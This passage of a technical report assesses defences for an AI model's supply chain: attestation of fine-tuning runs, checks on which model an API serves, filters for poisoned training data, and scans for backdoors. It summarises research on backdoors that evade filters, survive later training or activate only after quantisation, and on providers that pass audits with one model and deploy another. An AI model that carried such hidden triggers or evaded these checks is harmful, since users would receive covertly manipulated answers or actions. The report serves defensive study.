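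| Operation | Protected machine alone | With PAL\*M's hashing and attestation | Share of the total that PAL\*M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, data in memory | 268.3 minutes | 268.8 minutes | 0.2 per cent |
| Fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes | 1.4 per cent |
| Quantisation | 12.9 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 4.8 per cent |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 11 per cent |
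| One prompt | 15 seconds | 43 seconds | 66 per cent |

For a run of this size, attestation would add less than four minutes to about four and a half hours. These figures exclude the overhead of using a protected machine. Spoczynski and colleagues cite separate tests in which this overhead was below 10 per cent for models such as Llama 2. Attestation adds proportionally more time to dataset preparation, because hashing the data takes about as long as preparing it. With the data on disk, PAL\*M's checks accounted for about 40 per cent of the total time.

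For the conversion step, where hashes alone are a poor check, the quote would record that a known program turned the fine-tuned model into the quantised one.

Attestation would give the company much better evidence about the rented GPUs than its own log files, and it is practical for a model that fits on one GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave attested training across many machines to future work, so their results are little evidence of how well it would work for the developer of a large base model. Attestation also doesn't detect poisoned data. If 520 of the company's pairs are poisoned, the quote will still record that the model trained on all of them.

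### Repeating part of the run

A company without special hardware could try to check a training run by repeating parts of it. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run, together with the settings and the order of the data. A checker picks a few segments, trains each from its saved checkpoint to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

If the run has 100 segments, repeating 10 at random takes a tenth of the original computation. This check has a 10 per cent chance of including a single tampered-with segment, and about a 27 per cent chance of including at least one of three. That is poor protection against a brief attack. Most of Shumailov and colleagues' models learned the backdoor after only three to five specially chosen batches.

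Honest repetitions of a training run also tend to produce different results. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of addition matters. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with timing, software or the type of chip. The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step builds on the last.

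The checker therefore cannot just compare hashes and has to accept weights that are close enough. A tight tolerance will reject honest runs, while a loose one can let an attacker's changes go undetected. Proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme, applies this kind of check to saved checkpoints, but Duddu and colleagues cite later work showing that it is easy to evade. They also mention a scheme by Srivastava and colleagues that tries to make training deterministic and reduce the differences between types of hardware.

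Aguirre and Millet give nondeterminism and cost as the reasons nobody can validate an AIBOM by retraining the model. Cost is not much of an obstacle for the support company. If its training run takes four and a half hours on one GPU, it can repeat it with a second cloud provider. It should use the same type of GPU, the same container and seed, and any settings that force the software to add numbers in a fixed order. If the two models match exactly, an intruder could have tampered with the result only by making the same change at both providers. If they don't match, the company learns little, though a large difference in how the models answer test questions would justify investigating.

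Cryptography can be used to check a computation without repeating it or trusting a chip. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model resulted from a given training procedure without revealing the data. Such proofs are still far too slow for checking training runs. Duddu and colleagues cite a system that took 72 seconds to train and prove one epoch of logistic regression, a very simple kind of model, on about 262,000 records. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a figure of about 15 minutes to verify one training iteration of VGG11, an image network.

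### Checking which model the API serves

Once the assistant is in service, the company needs to know that the rented server is running the approved quantised model with the approved settings. Spoczynski and colleagues warn that a provider can save money by serving a smaller model than it promised. Aguirre and Millet describe a provider that passes an audit with one model and then deploys another.

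PAL\*M can attest to individual answers. The quote contains hashes of the prompt, the model, the tokenizer and the response, and for a chat it also covers the conversation so far. The company can compare the model's hash with that of its approved file. PAL\*M's definition of an answer does not separately list generation settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are, so the company would have to fix these settings in the virtual machine's image or add them to what the program measures.

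Attesting to a single answer is slow because the program has to hash the whole model, which took 27 of the 43 seconds in the one-prompt test. Over a session of 50 prompts, the program hashes the model only once, and the extra time falls to about 0.6 seconds a prompt. Duddu and colleagues also suggest having the TEE create a signing key when it starts, attest to that key once and use it to sign each answer. For a small text classifier that took 54 milliseconds to respond, this reduced the extra time from 30 milliseconds to 11.

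These methods have no measured error rates comparable to those of a filter or scanner. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead tested their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches a formal model for possible attacks. It found no way to forge or replay an attestation, assuming the hardware works as Intel and NVIDIA describe.

If the provider offers no attestation, the company can still test the API against its own copy of the quantised model. It can turn off random sampling, send the same prompts to both, and count how many answers differ. A few will differ anyway because of the same rounding differences that affect training.

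Suppose that 5 per cent of answers differ when the provider is honest and 30 per cent differ when it has substituted a cheaper version. If the company sends 20 prompts and raises an alarm when more than three answers differ, it would accuse an honest provider 1.6 per cent of the time and miss a substitution 11 per cent of the time. With 40 prompts and an alarm when more than five answers differ, it would make a false accusation about 1.4 per cent of the time and miss a substitution about 0.9 per cent of the time. The 5 and 30 per cent rates are illustrative, so the company would have to measure the normal rate of disagreement on a server it trusts before setting a threshold.

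A provider might recognise test prompts and use the right model only for those. To make this harder, the company can take real questions from its logs and regenerate the answers on its own machine. If the provider used a substitute for 5 per cent of requests, a random sample of 60 logged answers would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one substituted answer. Staff would need to keep random sampling off when the model generates answers, or record enough detail to repeat it.

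Comparing answers works best against a provider that swaps in a smaller or more heavily compressed model to save money, because that model's answers differ on ordinary questions. It works much less well against an intruder who loads a backdoored copy into the server's memory, because the test prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. Against that attack, the company would do better to run the assistant in a protected virtual machine and reject answers that lack a valid attestation.

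## Whether poisoned data can be told from clean data

Unlike hashes and attestations, data cleaning examines what the model would learn from the support company's training pairs. It assumes that poison strong enough to change the model must leave a trace that a filter can find.

Li and colleagues argued this on the grounds that an attacker who erased the trace would also weaken the attack. Critics reply that the trace may be real but too faint for any filter the company could run, especially if the attacker knows which filter it uses.

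### Attacks built to pass a known filter

Before large language models came into wide use, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five filters for poisoned data in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018, published in a journal in 2022). They used linear classifiers, simple models that label a sample by adding up weighted features such as word counts. Two of the filters removed samples far from the average of their class. The other three removed, respectively, samples that a trained model fitted badly, samples that departed from the main patterns of variation, and samples far from their nearest neighbours.

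None of the existing attacks tested got past these filters, but three new attacks designed with the filters in mind all did. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3 to 24 per cent, and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent.

The filters had different weaknesses. A nearest-neighbour filter flags isolated samples, so it misses poisoned samples that lie close to one another. A filter based on the class average is harder to evade by grouping samples, because a few samples barely move the average, but poisoned samples can still do damage while staying within its boundary. Discarding samples with a high loss did not work reliably either, because a poisoned model can fit the poisoned samples well, which gives them a low loss.

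Koh and colleagues tested conditions that favored the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method, and no person looked at the samples. The attacks also aimed to cause errors in general, and a company would soon notice if its spam detector misclassified one message in four. Still, the results showed that a filter's success against old attacks is weak evidence that it will work against an attacker who has studied it. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) extends the criticism to spectral signatures and activation clustering, which also assume that poison lies far from clean data.

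### How few documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, suggests that even the small amount of poison a filter misses can be enough to compromise a model. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The poison was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger.

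The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They considered a rise of 50 after the trigger a visible breakdown, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

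The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train each 13-billion-parameter model. The table shows how much more poison an attacker would have to supply if a filter removed most of it and each document had the same independent chance of getting through.

| Share of poison removed | Documents needed for 250 to get through | Share of the training data |
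|---|---|---|
| none | 250 | 0.00016 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 2,500 | 0.0016 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 25,000 | 0.016 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 250,000 | 0.16 per cent |

A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents would therefore force an attacker to place 250,000 of them where a developer will collect them, instead of 250. That is much harder, and somebody is more likely to notice. But the filter would also discard clean documents. If ordinary documents average 1,000 tokens, the training data contain 260 million of them, and a false positive rate of 1 per cent would discard 2.6 million. With only 250 poisoned documents in the data, about one flagged document in 10,000 would be poisoned, so nobody could check the flags by hand. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and find that even with a 99.9 per cent filter, the attacker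 would need to poison less than 0.0003 per cent of the data.

The weakest part of this arithmetic is the assumption that the filter catches or misses each document independently. A filter usually misses a document for a reason, such as its style or subject. An attacker who finds one kind of document that passes can write 250 more like it, and the effort required falls back to roughly its original level. The filter's average detection rate on known attacks is then little help in predicting the outcome.

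The gibberish in these experiments was also easy to spot, and a program that measures how predictable a text is should catch most of it. Souly and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence about how much poisoned data must survive cleaning for an attack to work, but not about whether that much could survive.

### Phantom Transfer

The most direct test of whether poisoned data can be told from clean data comes from research on subliminal learning, which researchers reported in 2025. A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has no apparent connection with the trait. In one example, a model passed on a fondness for owls through strings of random numbers. The effect almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it seemed a limited threat to companies that train on data from strangers.

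*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted the effect to work across model families. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to like a target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher then wrote brief answers to the 52,000 prompts of Alpaca, a public instruction dataset the size of the support company's. The researchers removed every answer that a word list or a language model connected with the target, then fine-tuned other models, the "students", on the rest.

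The remaining pairs look harmless. In the pro-UK dataset, for example, the answer to a question about what an API is reads "A software intermediary." But student models trained on these pairs often named the target when asked for their favourite country, religion, president or leader. Student models trained on clean answers to the same prompts did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

Draganov and colleagues first checked that their filters could stop ordinary attacks. One filter removed samples containing words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The other used a language model as a judge to look for suspicious themes and remove samples that matched them. Both caught every poisoned sample in a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was an odd inserted word. When given information about the attack, both also caught every poisoned sample in a dataset meant to give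 a model Hitler's persona. On a third dataset, which used Israeli dishes, the informed judge caught all the poisoned samples and the word filter caught none. A judge given the code also removed all 1,035 samples from each of two attacks that hide answers in innocent phrasing, and kept all 1,035 clean controls.

Against the Phantom Transfer attack, the word filter flagged 4 to 5 per cent of the poisoned samples and the judge about 1 per cent or less. Given a full description of the attack, including its target, the judge flagged 1.4 to 5.8 per cent. On clean data, the word filter and the judge without that description flagged 3.6 and 7.8 per cent, so they did no better than chance. The word filter picked up code formatting. The informed judge removed a few British-sounding answers, such as a list of party supplies that included bin liners.

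The table shows how often students named the target after each treatment. Each figure is an average over 16 models, covering four targets and four students, all trained on answers from Google's Gemma-3.

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Students naming the target |
|---|---|
| None | 51 per cent |
| Random removal of a tenth of the samples | 56 per cent |
| Word filter | 52 per cent |
| Word filter with a clean version of the dataset to compare | 53 per cent |
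| Language-model judge | 53 per cent |
| Judge with a full description of the attack | 48 per cent |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 36 per cent |

Random removal should have made almost no difference, so the five-point rise roughly indicates the size of the noise. Only paraphrasing had a clear effect, and it was unreliable. For GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 76 to 24 per cent, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 46 to 52 per cent.

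Draganov and colleagues tried five more defences on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, look for odd samples in a model's representations. After these, the student still named the target 30 to 82 per cent of the time. The test was rather unfair because every sample in the dataset was poisoned, which left no clean majority for the poisoned samples to stand out from. The team also took the representations from a general-purpose sentence encoder, whereas Tran and colleagues designed spectral signatures for the network that had trained on the poison.

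The fifth defence was a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples of the actual poison. It sorted samples into five groups (clean data and one for each of the four targets) and was right 30 to 40 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Removing every sample it did not classify as clean reduced the rate for Stalin to zero, but the rates for the other three targets stayed between 34 and 56 per cent.

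### A trace too faint to use

The classifier's results show that the poison leaves a trace, but very little of it in each sample. For example, a classifier that flagged 50 per cent of poisoned pairs and 40 per cent of clean ones would be nearly useless for judging a single pair. But out of 1,000 pairs, it would flag about 400 if all were clean and 500 if all were poisoned, with chance variation of only about 15 either way. The company could tell a wholly poisoned dataset from a clean one quite easily, although it could not say what was wrong with any particular pair.

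This stops working when poisoned data makes up too little of the dataset. In the company's dataset, 520 poisoned pairs would raise the expected number of flags from 20,800 to 20,852, while chance alone would shift the total by about 110. The company would also lack the examples of the attack needed to train the classifier. A filter can fail even when the poison leaves a trace, which weakens the argument that effective poison must be detectable.

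### What audits of the trained models found

Because the filters failed, Draganov and colleagues examined the student models with the pro-Reagan preference. They used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model prompts the model being tested and another judges the conversation. Petri hardly distinguished the poisoned models from a clean one. With its default instructions, it scored the poisoned models 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the clean model 6.4.

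Asking the models questions such as "What's your favorite thing?" worked better. A GPT-5 judge, deciding whether something was off, flagged the poisoned models every time and the clean one 30 per cent of the time. The judge was much worse at identifying the cause. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40 per cent of cases for GPT-4.1 and 30 per cent for Gemma-3, but never for the other two student models.

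The team also made a backdoored version by mixing 25,000 poisoned pairs with 25,000 clean ones. Models trained on this mix favoured Catholicism more when the prompt mentioned Reagan, and the effect survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. Direct questioning raised suspicion 80 per cent of the time for Gemma-3, 0 to 20 per cent for the other three models and 10 per cent for the clean model. No explanation mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. The clean model was a Gemma-3 in every comparison, so the figures for the other students are rough. The results still suggest that an audit can detect a general change in a model's preferences but will often miss one that depends on a trigger.

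In the published results, models trained on poisoned data also scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, which is another possible warning sign. GPT-4.1 scored 70 per cent after training on Gemma-3's clean answers and 50 to 64 per cent after training on its poisoned ones. Gemma-3's score fell from 43 per cent to between 9 and 27. The gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. A company would struggle to use these scores as a check, because it would need a clean version of the same dataset to know what score to expect.

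### How far the result reaches

Phantom Transfer shows that filters can fail completely, even when the defender knows about the attack. The main experiments planted preferences, which are mild compared with insecure code or dangerous advice. Draganov and colleagues also used the attack to make a Llama model claim to be smarter than other models or people, which it did in every test. They did not try to plant harmful actions, so the paper does not show that the attack would work for those.

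The attacker also has limited control over the outcome. In another test with 30 public figures, only eight gained 20 percentage points or more in the largest student model. Neil Armstrong gained 54 points, while George Orwell and Pablo Picasso gained nothing. GPT-4.1 produced almost no useful poison for Stalin. Backdoors also worked much worse with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target than the other way round.

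All the answers were very short, as expected in a dataset meant to teach brevity, but answers in most support data run to several sentences. Longer answers might carry the preference more strongly or reveal it. The samples looked harmless to the researchers, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern. They usually trained each combination of model, target and defence only once because of the cost, so the averages are more reliable than the individual figures.

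The most important limitation is the share of the data that was poisoned. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and the backdoored ones were half poisoned. An attacker who adds a few hundred pairs to a public collection would poison a much smaller share of it.

### The number of poisoned samples or their share

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents decides whether an attack works, and that their share of the training data hardly matters. They got the same result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and adding more clean data made little difference. They also planted a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, and its success rate depended on the number of poisoned samples.

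Draganov and colleagues found instead that the share of poisoned samples mattered more than their number. In their experiments, 2,000 poisoned samples among 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as 4,000 among 6,000, a share of 40 per cent in both cases. The type of prompt also mattered. A dataset of 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, made the student name the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for moderately open-ended prompts.

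Both findings could be right, because the attacks teach different things. Clean data almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the model's response to it. But every answer in the dataset probably shifts a general preference a little, and clean answers pull the model back towards neutral. This would explain why dilution weakens Phantom Transfer and not the gibberish attack, but neither team has tested the explanation directly. The two studies also cover very different ranges of dataset size, since Draganov and colleagues used datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 samples.

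The support company's best defence depends on which finding applies. If an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data, the company can weaken the attack by adding data it trusts, and a filter that removes half the poisoned pairs helps somewhat. If success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, extra clean data won't help much, and the filter has to cut that number below some fixed level. The filter with a 90 per cent true positive rate would leave 52 of the 520 poisoned pairs. That may be too many, since 20 were enough to plant a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B when they came at the start of fine-tuning.

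For an attack like Phantom Transfer, 520 pairs may well be too few. A greater concern for the company is a public collection generated entirely with a biased model. If half the company's data came from that collection, it would have 26,000 poisoned pairs, close to the mixture in the backdoor experiment. Reading the pairs would probably not reveal the poisoning. With a record of who produced the collection and which model they used, the company would at least know whom it was trusting.

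### Poison that looks like ordinary work

Two other experiments used smaller amounts of poison or more harmful goals, and filters did badly in both. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies a company that fine-tunes a model on conversations contributed by its users. The attacker wants the finished model to repeat other people's questions. With 50 poisoned examples, one model reproduced 8.8 per cent of the training questions almost word for word, compared with 2.4 per cent without poison.

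To test filtering, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones, all about mathematics. They ran three anomaly detectors, each on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. They also had a language model judge whether each example was suitable for training. The best set-up was a detector that read only the answers. It caught 39 per cent of the poisoned examples, and 37 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.378. Five of the nine detector set-ups caught nothing, and the language model caught 4 per cent of the poisoned examples.

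Furukawa and Oprea set these detectors to flag 2 per cent of the data, the true share of poison, which a real company would not know. Even the best detector would have left about 61 poisoned examples, and in several tests 50 such examples worked about as well as 100. A filter that counts repeated phrases across the dataset might have caught more, because the planted requests shared a fixed opening phrase.

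*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for models that write hardware designs. The poisoned examples taught a model to add a hidden malicious circuit when the prompt contained a trigger. The defence removed designs whose structure resembled known malicious circuits and rewrote suspicious wording in the prompts. After this cleaning, the attack success rate fell only from 94 to 91 per cent for one model and from 96 to 94 per cent for another. On a test of 125 prompts, that is about four fewer successful attacks for the first model and two or three fewer for the second.

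The filter had been trained on the same families of malicious circuits, so the conditions favoured it. Rezakhani and colleagues do not report what share of the poison it removed, so it is unclear whether the filter missed most of the poison or caught most of it and left enough for the attack to work. Rewriting users' prompts as they reached the finished model helped much more, cutting the success rates to 37 and 40 per cent without any cleaning. Using both methods brought the rates to 33 and 37 per cent, so cleaning added only a little, at least in this specialised kind of code.

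### The defenders' reply

Advocates of cleaning can accept these results and still recommend filters, because filters force attackers to use methods that are harder to carry out and less reliable. Most attackers are not researchers with access to the clean data, and the older attacks in Koh and colleagues' tests failed against basic filters. Phantom Transfer needed a large amount of specially generated data, whereas the crude backdoor that the same filters caught needed only an inserted word.

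Some evidence also suggests that hiding poison weakens it, as happened in one test of TraceGuard. Hiding may also limit Phantom Transfer, which reliably changes only certain preferences and seems to need a large share of the data. If every well-hidden attack has such limits, a company that filters its data will mostly face attacks that do less harm.

This is a good argument for running a filter, but not for trusting data that have passed one. The defenders' case is strongest for conspicuous behaviour, such as the malicious link that GradSentry caught in every test. It is much weaker for a wrong rule about refunds, which reads like any other support answer. A company's statement in its AIBOM that it filtered the data is therefore better evidence against the first kind of attack than against the second.

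### An experiment that could decide the matter

The studies so far have not tested whether small amounts of hidden poison can be effective. Souly and colleagues used tiny amounts of conspicuous poison, while Draganov and colleagues used huge amounts of hidden poison.

They could start with 52,000 ordinary support pairs with answers of normal length and add hidden poison at shares from 0.1 to 50 per cent. The poison should have a harmful target, such as a wrong refund rule that appears only after a trigger. The defenders should know neither the target nor the share. They should be able to use the model's gradients, comparisons across the whole dataset and judges that read the text, and human reviewers should check a sample. The attackers should then be allowed to adapt to those defences.

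After each round, the researchers would retrain the model and measure the attack success rate as well as the share of poison caught. They would also need the control that Li and colleagues used, in which the same number of pairs is removed at random. If the attack always failed once the poison was subtle enough to pass the filters, the advocates of cleaning would be right that effective poison can be detected. If 520 pairs could plant the refund rule while the filters flagged them no more often than clean pairs, the company could not rely on any of those filters to stop a careful attacker.

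## Whether a finished model can be cleared of backdoors

For its downloaded base model, the support company has to rely on tests of the model itself. If the model answers 3,000 typical questions without a serious error, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that such errors affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 typical questions. But this result provides almost no evidence about backdoors, because typical questions don't contain their triggers.

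A scanner that looks for the trigger or its traces does better, but it may still miss some kinds of backdoor. Critics of scanning doubt that a scan that finds nothing can ever justify trusting a model, and they can point to a proof that some backdoors are undetectable.

### What the proof covers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

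They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the firm's model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A test that tried every possible key could still succeed but would take impossibly long.

The first of the paper's two main constructions defeats a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. The firm gives the model a signature checker that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible digital signature. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the model answers them normally. When the checker finds one, it overrides the model's answer. A tester who found a working trigger would have forged a signature, so finding the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning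 functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

This construction works for any classifier. A tester who can read the weights might notice the checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it, but still could not produce a working trigger.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The firm runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only by drawing the random weights so that they contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are also the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A similar construction for another type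 of single-layer network relies on a different problem, sparse PCA.

The two proofs show that no efficient test can clear every possible model, so a scan cannot be a guarantee, though it can still provide evidence about the kinds of backdoor that attackers actually use. Neither proof shows that every practical backdoor is undetectable. Developers of language models adjust all the weights during training, and the second proof does not establish that the hidden pattern would survive this. Goldwasser and colleagues call that construction a proof of concept, and they think that backdoors planted by poisoning the data would probably be detectable.

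One possible remedy is for the customer to supply the random numbers and demand proof that the training used them. The support company can do something like this for its own fine-tuning by choosing the random seed and asking for an attestation, but not for the base model, which somebody else has already trained.

### Backdoors that arrive through the data

Whoever wrote the 520 poisoned pairs in the company's dataset does not control the weights or the random numbers, and so is in a weaker position than the bank's supplier. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only label training examples cannot give a backdoor this kind of protection.

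The backdoor works only if the model learns from the examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor won't work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret key determined which lists were triggers. When the key depended on one position in the list, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85 to 93 per cent. When the key depended on all 16 positions, both sets of models scored about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

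The proof is of limited use to the support company because it assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, and finding the first one is usually the hard part. In another experiment, Kaneko used an older trigger-reconstruction program to propose likely triggers and labeled them using the backdoored model's responses. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but mostly failed when it required ten strings together. The program also had access to the exact message that the backdoor produced, which a real defender probably would not know.

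The proof also does not protect against a supplier who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A base model's developer could in principle do the same.

### Searching 800 poisoned models

*ToxScreen* tests how well a defender can check a model for backdoors using its weights and a suspected behaviour, but without the training data or a trusted model for comparison. The researchers fine-tuned six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, usually with 10 per cent of the training examples poisoned. The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, adopt a very negative tone or criticise a particular person. The triggers included the token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, names for Joe Biden and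 Gen-Z slang. Any discussion of the targeted person activated the backdoor that criticised them. The researchers also trained a matching clean model for every configuration.

The benchmark compares four ways of drawing out the hidden behaviour. Three are the gradient-based searches that found jailbreaks instead of triggers. One of these looks for a string that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and another also tries to suppress the model's internal refusal signal.

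The fourth method is a simple look-up. The team inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, into about 150 prompts, then ranked the insertions by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 comparisons and in the top three in 17.

These conditions made the look-up easier, because the testers included the trigger among the candidates and put each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. The support company could try every token in its model's vocabulary, which would cover a trigger like "pls" but not a longer phrase. Even 24,000 candidates would require 3.6 million answers.

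Even a first-place ranking can be meaningless when many other tokens have the same effect as the trigger. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of the random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger hardly stood out. In another, which was supposed to refuse harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens worked as jailbreaks. The researchers reasonably say that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious, but the company still can't tell from this whether anyone planted a backdoor.

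The weight analysis is meant to separate triggers from jailbreaks. It uses the model's activations to calculate a number, *B*, that measures a behaviour such as refusal. It then computes ∂²*B*/∂θ∂*x*, where θ is the weights and *x* is the input. This derivative describes how a small change in the input would alter the weights' influence on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how strongly the input affects that influence. A trigger should route the computation around the refusal mechanism, which lowers σ₁. If σ₁ is 10 for the plain prompt and 3 after adding a candidate trigger, the candidate's ratio is 0.3.

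Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and nearly none of the planted triggers, which makes the filter a promising way to shorten the list of candidates. But the paper gives a cut-off of 0.70 when it describes the method and uses 0.80 in its results, so the filter needs a test on new models with the cut-off fixed beforehand. The researchers also think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's situation instead of a few tokens, and they did not test any triggers of that kind.

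### Backdoors that survive later training

The company's own fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor that scanning missed. In an early study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors survived safety training. That attack required access to fine-tuning, which most outsiders do not have.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of web text. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled.

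One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear in a user's own request. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

| After this stage of clean training | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
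|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example conversations and tasks | 92.0 per cent | 13.1 per cent |
| Preference training, which favours answers that people prefer | 91.3 per cent | 13.8 per cent |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks | 92.7 per cent | 10.5 per cent |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would on a single try. A backdoor that worked on 8 per cent of attempts, at the same rate for every prompt, would also score about 93 per cent. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

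Tests without the trigger gave almost no sign of the backdoor. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples when given the attack prompts with the trigger removed. Their general ability was about the same as that of clean models.

The attack was also stronger in larger models. With the file-path trigger, its success rate after all the training was 13 per cent in the smallest model, then 52 and 93 per cent as size increased. All of these models are small, and Hu and colleagues do not know whether the trend continues in much larger ones. When far less of the data was poisoned (2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent), the rare string still worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, although this figure comes from a single training run.

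Souly and colleagues found that clean training does sometimes help against backdoors. But the support company would not know whether its 52,000 pairs had removed a backdoor from the base model, because it has no trigger to test with.

### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

A backdoor can also stay dormant until somebody quantises the model. Quantisation rounds the weights, so many slightly different models become identical. Rounding to the nearest tenth, for example, turns both 0.26 and 0.34 into 0.3. An attacker can therefore publish a model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once quantised.

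In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), Tian, Suya and colleagues built image classifiers with backdoors that take effect when the model is compressed. In most tests, the backdoors succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time after compression, but two leading detectors were unlikely to find anything wrong with the full-size models.

Researchers have since found the same problem in language models. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) built translation models that did not confuse friend and foe in military messages at full precision, but swapped them in up to 85 per cent of cases after quantisation. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn, and the effect varied with the quantisation method. In one test in *AGENTQ* (2026), an agent had to calculate an investment return. In all ten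 runs at full precision, it made the correct tool call and stopped. When quantised to 4 bits, it went on to make unrequested calls, whether or not the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

Attacks of this kind usually require control over the model's data and training, an assumption that *Mind the Gap* (2025) states. The attack in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that a company adds to a model it already trusts. The adapter passed tests with the full-precision model but changed selected decisions once the model was quantised, for instance by labelling prohibited content as safe. It worked with five quantisation methods, and the attacker did not need to know the victim's settings. The support company would face this risk if it downloaded a customer-service adapter instead of doing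 its own fine-tuning.

Quantisation can disable a backdoor too, but *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found it an unreliable defence. In one model that reads text in images, the backdoor still worked 96 per cent of the time at 4 bits but not at all at 8 bits. Scanning a model at one precision is therefore weak evidence about the same model at another.

The remedy is to test the model in the form people will use. The table shows the most that a perfect scan of each version could reveal in the support company's pipeline.

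| Version scanned | Backdoors it could reveal | Backdoors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded base model | those already active at full precision | those that quantisation activates, and any that the 52,000 pairs add |
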